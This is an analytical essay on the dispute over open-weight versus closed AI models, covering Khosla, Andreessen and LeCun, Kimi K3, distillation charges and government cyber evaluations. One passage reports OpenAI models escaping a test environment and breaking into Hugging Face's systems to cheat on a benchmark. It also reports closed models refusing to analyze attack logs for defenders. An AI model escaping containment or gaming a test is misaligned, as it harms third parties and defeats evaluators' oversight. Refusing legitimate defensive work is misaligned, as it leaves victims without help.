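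He did not foresee that many of these models would be Chinese. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open models went from as little as 1.2 percent of weekly OpenRouter traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. In the year to November 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together handled about 20 trillion tokens, against 4 trillion for Meta's Llama. An American rule against publishing frontier weights would therefore make startups more dependent on Chinese open models, which is an awkward result for Khosla.

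Khosla's rule would also hurt startups less than a general ban, since a company that can manage with a model a few months old might hardly notice the rule. The companies hurt would be those competing directly with products built on the latest closed models.

Open models may not keep the frontier competitive. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that the leading developers will become an oligopoly, like today's cloud computing market, because their technology is so hard to replicate. It also predicts that open models will create more value overall, spread across many companies. If that is right, the cost of building frontier models will concentrate the industry even without help from regulators.

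### Security through openness

Andreessen told Tyler Cowen that hiding code does not remove its flaws, and that a thief who gets hold of the code has a complete index of them (Conversations with Tyler, *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, 2024). He therefore thought it safer to publish the code and design it to be secure even against people who have read it.

This is good advice for ordinary software, and cryptographers have long followed it. A competent reader can notice that a program fails to check a password, but nobody can inspect a model's weights that way. Andreessen himself described a language model earlier in the interview as "a giant matrix of numbers". Each number means almost nothing alone, and the model's behavior comes from billions of them acting together. Researchers can trace only some of what happens inside.

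Casado knew of this objection and told the Senate that recent advances "have now solved this problem", which was not true in 2023 and still isn't.

Open weights help security research in another way, by letting outsiders run any experiment they like on the model, including attacks that a company might forbid on its own service. These outsiders may find weaknesses that the developer missed. But attackers can run the same experiments, and weaknesses are harder to fix in a published model than in open-source software. Users of open-source software install the repaired version because the flaw put them at risk. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version too, but if the weakness is that the model will help plan a cyberattack, anyone who wants that help will keep the old copy.

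The developer of a closed model can correct it for every user at once and can block a customer who misuses it. But the developer can also change or withdraw a model that honest users rely on.

Andreessen also argued to Cowen that every threat from AI calls for a matching defense, and that defenders can use AI too. Understanding AI similarly suggested that AI models might help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. If so, that would be a serious reason to make capable models widely available. But it depends on whether defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers find and exploit them, which the history of open-source software cannot show.

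### LeCun's case

In March 2024, LeCun complained that nobody wanted to ban closed AI while some people lobbied against open AI. His complaint was partly about fairness. He presented his side as content to let OpenAI keep its secrets and asking only for the same freedom to publish. This was slightly too generous, because Musk, who sided with Andreessen in the thread, had started the quarrel with a lawsuit asking a court to make OpenAI open its technology. But a lawsuit by one founder over one company's promises is much narrower than a campaign to outlaw closed models.

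The asymmetry does not show that the restrictions would be wrong. Supporters thought that publishing a dangerous model could harm everyone and could not be undone, whereas keeping one closed mainly disappoints people who wanted to use it. Anyone who agrees that publishing carries this risk will not think it unfair to treat it differently from keeping a model closed.

In May LeCun argued that Khosla's fear of China was misguided because Chinese scientists and engineers were talented enough to innovate without American models, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Clashes With Early OpenAI Investor Vinod Khosla*. Later events support his view of their ability. Nagle and Yue credit investment by Chinese developers for much of the speed with which open models have recently caught up, and DeepSeek overtook Llama in use within about a year of LeCun's post.

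But even a capable rival can benefit from free weights, so LeCun's point weakens Khosla's case mainly by shortening the delay that secrecy could cause. If Chinese developers will match a model in three months anyway, withholding it delays them by three months.

LeCun added that the Chinese government feared losing control of AI more than democratic governments did. Even if that is true, Chinese companies have still published their models.

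His positive argument was that people everywhere should have a wide choice of AI assistants, and he wrote that this could "*only*" come about through open platforms that others could fine-tune. People will increasingly get information through these assistants, so if a handful of companies control them all, those companies' views of politics, history and religion will reach almost everyone. Open weights let a newspaper, a university or a small country train an assistant on its own language and values without asking the developer's permission.

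"Only" is too strong, since a company with closed models can also let customers adapt them. But the company would still decide what customers may change, and it could withdraw the service. A better objection is that this kind of diversity requires good open models, but not the best ones. Khosla's exception for older models would allow much of it. LeCun could answer that most people will choose the most capable assistant, so diversity among weaker ones would do little good. The OpenRouter data give him some support, since most users in 2025 paid for closed models even when cheaper open ones scored as well.

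### Who stood to gain

Each side accused the other of arguing for its own profit, and both had grounds. Khosla had a stake in OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener it held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including developers of open-source models. The firm has also invested in OpenRouter and employs some of the researchers behind *State of AI*. Nagle, whose research finds much unused value in open models, has a post at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

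Meta's interest was less obvious, because it was giving away models that were expensive to train. Zuckerberg said in July 2024 that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data center designs, because suppliers then standardized on them, and he hoped for similar benefits from AI. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They concluded that developers publish models largely for longer-term reasons. This fits Zuckerberg's account, and it means a company may stop publishing models when its strategy changes.

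After the defeat of SB 1047, Casado said, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias" (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). He thought investors should be heard but should not lead the debate, and admitted that he had been leading it on this bill. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, had warned against confusing the interests of technology companies and venture capitalists with the public's (Semafor, *The brewing storm over California's AI bill*), a warning that applies equally to Khosla.

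Khosla has attacked American and European regulators, so he does not fit the image of an investor who welcomes regulation. He said that Lina Khan, then FTC chair, "is not a rational human being", according to Web Summit's *FTC chair Lina Khan 'is not a rational human being'*. But Khan's job was to protect competition, and she favored open-weight models, so Khosla had his own reasons to dislike her as an investor in the leading closed company.

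Knowing these interests is most useful for judging claims that rest on the speaker's word. When Ramaswamy wrote that the training costs of early-stage startups "routinely exceed" $100 million, he had a reason to exaggerate, so readers should want to see the accounts. The same applies to Khosla's estimates of what secrecy would gain. But fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards whether or not Meta profits from publishing the model, and open models are cheaper regardless of who funded the study.

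Investments also do not explain why leading researchers disagreed about SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Li had her own AI company by then, but Hinton had left Google the year before and could speak freely.

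## Kimi K3 and the 2026 dispute over restricting open models

When Khosla and Andreessen argued in March 2024, the best-known open-weight model, Llama 2, was a generation behind the frontier. By July 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and one of them was good enough that officials in Washington reportedly considered a ban.

### DeepSeek R1

The change became obvious in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced its own model of this kind, o1, only four months earlier. On X, Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" and, because it was open, "a profound gift to the world." Khosla wrote on X that one of his startups had found R1 making the same mistakes as o1, which he took as a strong sign that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI.

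Shared mistakes are weak evidence of copying, since models trained on much the same internet text may make the same mistakes. OpenAI had never published o1's weights and hid the model's full reasoning from users, so if Khosla was right, DeepSeek copied from o1 despite the precautions he favored.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights, also called parameters, on 27 July. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot divided the model into 896 "experts" and activates only 16 for any given token, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* cites the company's estimate that K3 turned computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as the earlier Kimi K2.

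Within a day, K3 ranked first on Arena for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third, behind those two, on Artificial Analysis's broader index, which is the better guide to overall ability. Either result was remarkable for a company with far less money and computing power than its American rivals.

K3 was also cheap, at $15 per million output tokens. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* put its cost roughly 40 percent below that of American competitors, while *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI Pits LLM Giants* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026) put it at about a third of theirs. Demand rose so fast that Moonshot stopped taking new sign-ups four days after the announcement.

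David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, blamed American regulation for the result, complaining of state rules, bans on new data centers and a push for federal approval of models before release. Khosla agreed and added that immigration policy was "scaring away brilliant talent", according to TNW's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"*.

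Sacks's explanation doesn't fit the rankings well. Interconnects placed Moonshot ahead of Google and Meta, which had far more computing power and worked under the same American rules as the two companies ranked above Moonshot. Khosla's added point about immigration has at least one suggestive example. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, though that alone does not show that immigration rules sent him home.

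### The distillation charge

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. He wrote that the company had built an internal platform that queried American models on a large scale and switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips, probably obtained in Thailand. Anthropic's head of public policy thanked him. Moonshot did not respond to Nextgov's request for comment. Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026) includes none of the evidence behind the charge.

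The dates limit how much Fable can have contributed to K3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates Fable 5's public release to around 9 June, five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. According to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), the administration effectively forced Fable off the market later that month over security concerns. Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs late in training, when good examples can still help a lot, but could hardly have built the whole model from them. It may have distilled earlier American models for longer.

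Several observers doubted that distillation explained K3's quality. Interconnects wrote that it had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) argued that the narrow gap made it much harder to credit distillation alone, though he considered distillation a real problem. The head of Arena told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese developers advance only by learning from American models. Arena and Interconnects were not neutral, since both signed the July letter defending open weights, but Chan reached much the same view.

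The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot later attributed K3's gains to its own architecture. He points out that the company produced a stronger model, K3.1 Pro, in October, after Anthropic had tightened its defenses against distillation. This is some evidence for Moonshot's account, though the company might have found a way around the defenses or kept outputs it had collected earlier.

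Both explanations are a problem for a policy of keeping weights secret. If Kratsios was right, a rival can learn a good deal from a closed model just by using it. If K3 owed little to distillation, then LeCun was right in 2024 that Chinese engineers could innovate without American models. A developer could prevent distillation by not selling access to its best models. Semafor noted that the leading labs might then use their models to run their own businesses, with a huge advantage over everyone else. That would be a more extreme form of the concentration of power Andreessen warned about.

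Kratsios's account also conflicts with Andreessen's 2024 assumption that China was already downloading American research and code every night. A company holding stolen weights would have little reason to build a covert platform to query the model. Perhaps Chinese intelligence had the weights and didn't share them with Moonshot, but nobody has shown that either.

### The letter and Anthropic's reply

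On 24 July, Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Palantir and 20 other companies and organizations published a letter, reproduced in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights widen access to AI, lower prices and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of a model once they release it, but they thought prohibition was the wrong response. They wrote that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

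They could point to an incident that month, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to try to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that commercial closed models refused on security grounds to analyze the attack logs, so Hugging Face's staff used open models they could run themselves. This is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender. Closed developers could reduce the problem by giving verified security teams fewer restrictions, but a victim under attack may not have time to apply.

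The letter had 132 signatories by 28 July (Caixin Global, 2026) and more than 270 by 3 August (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). OpenAI joined over the first weekend. This was surprising because *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI as China closes gap* (The Business Times, 2026) had reported, citing five people close to the discussions, that OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised concerns about Chinese open models with regulators in Washington. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told reporters that "having more models is a good thing". But Dean Ball, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said he expected the government to leave Chinese models legal and use vague official guidance to make companies nervous about using them. Weber and Renbarger wondered whether he was predicting this or hoping for it.

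The letter never mentions China, so OpenAI could sign it without giving up its reported concerns. The letter defends open weights in general and distillation as a common technique, but also calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying from closed models.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's site that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build AI more powerful than America's, whether or not it published the weights. He thought the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trained in secret and gave only to the army and the security ministry. He also feared that criminals or terrorists would use open models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but argued that banning American businesses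 from using the models would not stop such people, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

Amodei proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputed the signatories' claim that wide access favors defenders. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, but producing and distributing a defense would take years.

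His denial was accurate, but the testing requirement could still keep some models closed. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier releases that fail independent safety tests, Axios reported. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so a capable one would probably be more likely to fail. Whether that is a fault in the proposal or its purpose depends on how dangerous the model is, as with SB 1047. American law also could not force Moonshot to have a model tested before posting its weights from Beijing. Amodei acknowledged that effective testing would need to be global and hoped that China would cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons.

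Khosla does not appear to have taken a public position on the letter or on a ban. Khosla Ventures is not listed as a signatory, although two companies it backed, OpenAI and GitLab, are. In 2024 he had objected to America giving its technology away. That argument would not have committed him to a ban on the models China was giving away, which officials were considering in 2026.

### What governments did

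The Trump administration tried to distinguish open models from copying. In an April memo to federal agencies, Kratsios had complained about "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he praised open-weight models and legitimate distillation in the same post that accused Moonshot. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft with sanctions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The year before, officials had considered putting Chinese labs on that list and issuing an order to make American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models.

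By late October the NSA, CISA and the FBI had also moved against distillation, 佘 wrote. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and accounts of that release mention no American ban on open weights. In June the government had forced two closed American models, Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, off the market, which was more direct interference than the downloadable Chinese model had faced by November.

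Washington went further on hardware. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese labs had used such data centers abroad to get access to Nvidia chips without importing them. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. If they are right, controlling chips would slow Moonshot far more than keeping American weights secret does, much as uranium mattered more than bomb designs in the 1940s.

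Interconnects noted that Xi Jinping had committed China to open-source AI in a speech the week K3 appeared. On 16 October, however, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Those exports would still need a license, so Beijing could gain more say over future releases. American startups that have come to rely on Chinese models would then depend on Beijing's permission for new ones.

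### How far behind open models are

Raschka measured the capability gap as the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached a given score and the day the weights of an open model with the same score became public. He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

| Model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind at release |
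|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 |
| R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so its size depends on when it is measured.

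K3 was less of a change than the alarm in July suggested, since Llama 3.1 had come closer to the frontier two years earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models had already trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. American companies no longer made the best open models, which was a newer development.

Raschka cautions that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The true American lead is therefore probably longer than three months. Government vetting further shortens the measured lead by holding finished models back from the public.

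The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 16 October) reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open model on its cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score matched those of closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had estimated the gap for slightly older open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap widened again.

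The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), had tested K3 itself before Moonshot released the weights. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious kind of break-in. The best American models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small and badly protected systems.

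K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on. A criminal who cannot get past those safeguards may find K3 more useful than a stronger American model.

### Khosla's case after K3

Keeping American weights secret no longer prevents near-frontier models from circulating in China or elsewhere. In 2023, Khosla hoped to slow China by six months to a year. The measured gap in general ability is now about three months, so secrecy could not delay China that long unless unreleased models have a much longer lead than public ones. In cybersecurity, a delay of about six months still looks possible.

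His exception for models below the state of the art now covers every leading American open model. Amazon gave Chinese labs little by publishing Ergo, which scores below a model Moonshot had already posted. Publishing Fable 5.2, which led the index in December, would give them about three months of progress at once.

A few months may matter because defenders need time to repair their software, a reason Khosla did not stress in 2024. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from October in which GLM-5.3 exploited the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. For about $1,000 each, it turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. If software companies get stronger models some months before everyone else, they can find and repair more flaws first. Interconnects, which opposes restrictions on open models, called this an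 "incredibly safe equilibrium" for the most capable systems.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, had argued that even an open release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 would have been more or less fine, noting that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level without a visible disaster. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, he was less comfortable and doubted that "fine" was the right word (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). He still largely held his view, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. A few weeks without a disaster is a short test, though, and attackers do not always announce themselves.

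Khosla's worry about global influence is now a reason to release models openly. Chinese companies supply the cheap models that anyone can adapt, and an American company that keeps its weights private leaves that market to them.

### Andreessen's case after K3

Andreessen said in 2024 that restricting open models would not stop China, and K3 supports that claim. His complaint about lobbying is also better supported now, because five people described OpenAI and Anthropic raising concerns about their open competitors. But those sources did not say that either company had asked for a ban, and OpenAI signed the letter within days.

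K3's success does not show that publishing American frontier weights would have been harmless. K3 was well behind the best American models at the task governments worried about most. If Anthropic had posted the weights of Mythos 5 in June, anyone with enough hardware would have had those stronger abilities at once, including people who could not train a model like K3. Moonshot might also have gone further if it had started from American weights.

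The closest thing to a test is Llama 3.1, which was 71 days behind the frontier when Meta published it in July 2024. No catastrophe followed, though models of that time could do much less damage than those of 2026, and it is hard to say how much Chinese developers learned from it. Andreessen can fairly cite the release against the more alarming predictions of 2024, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that can break into a company's network by itself.
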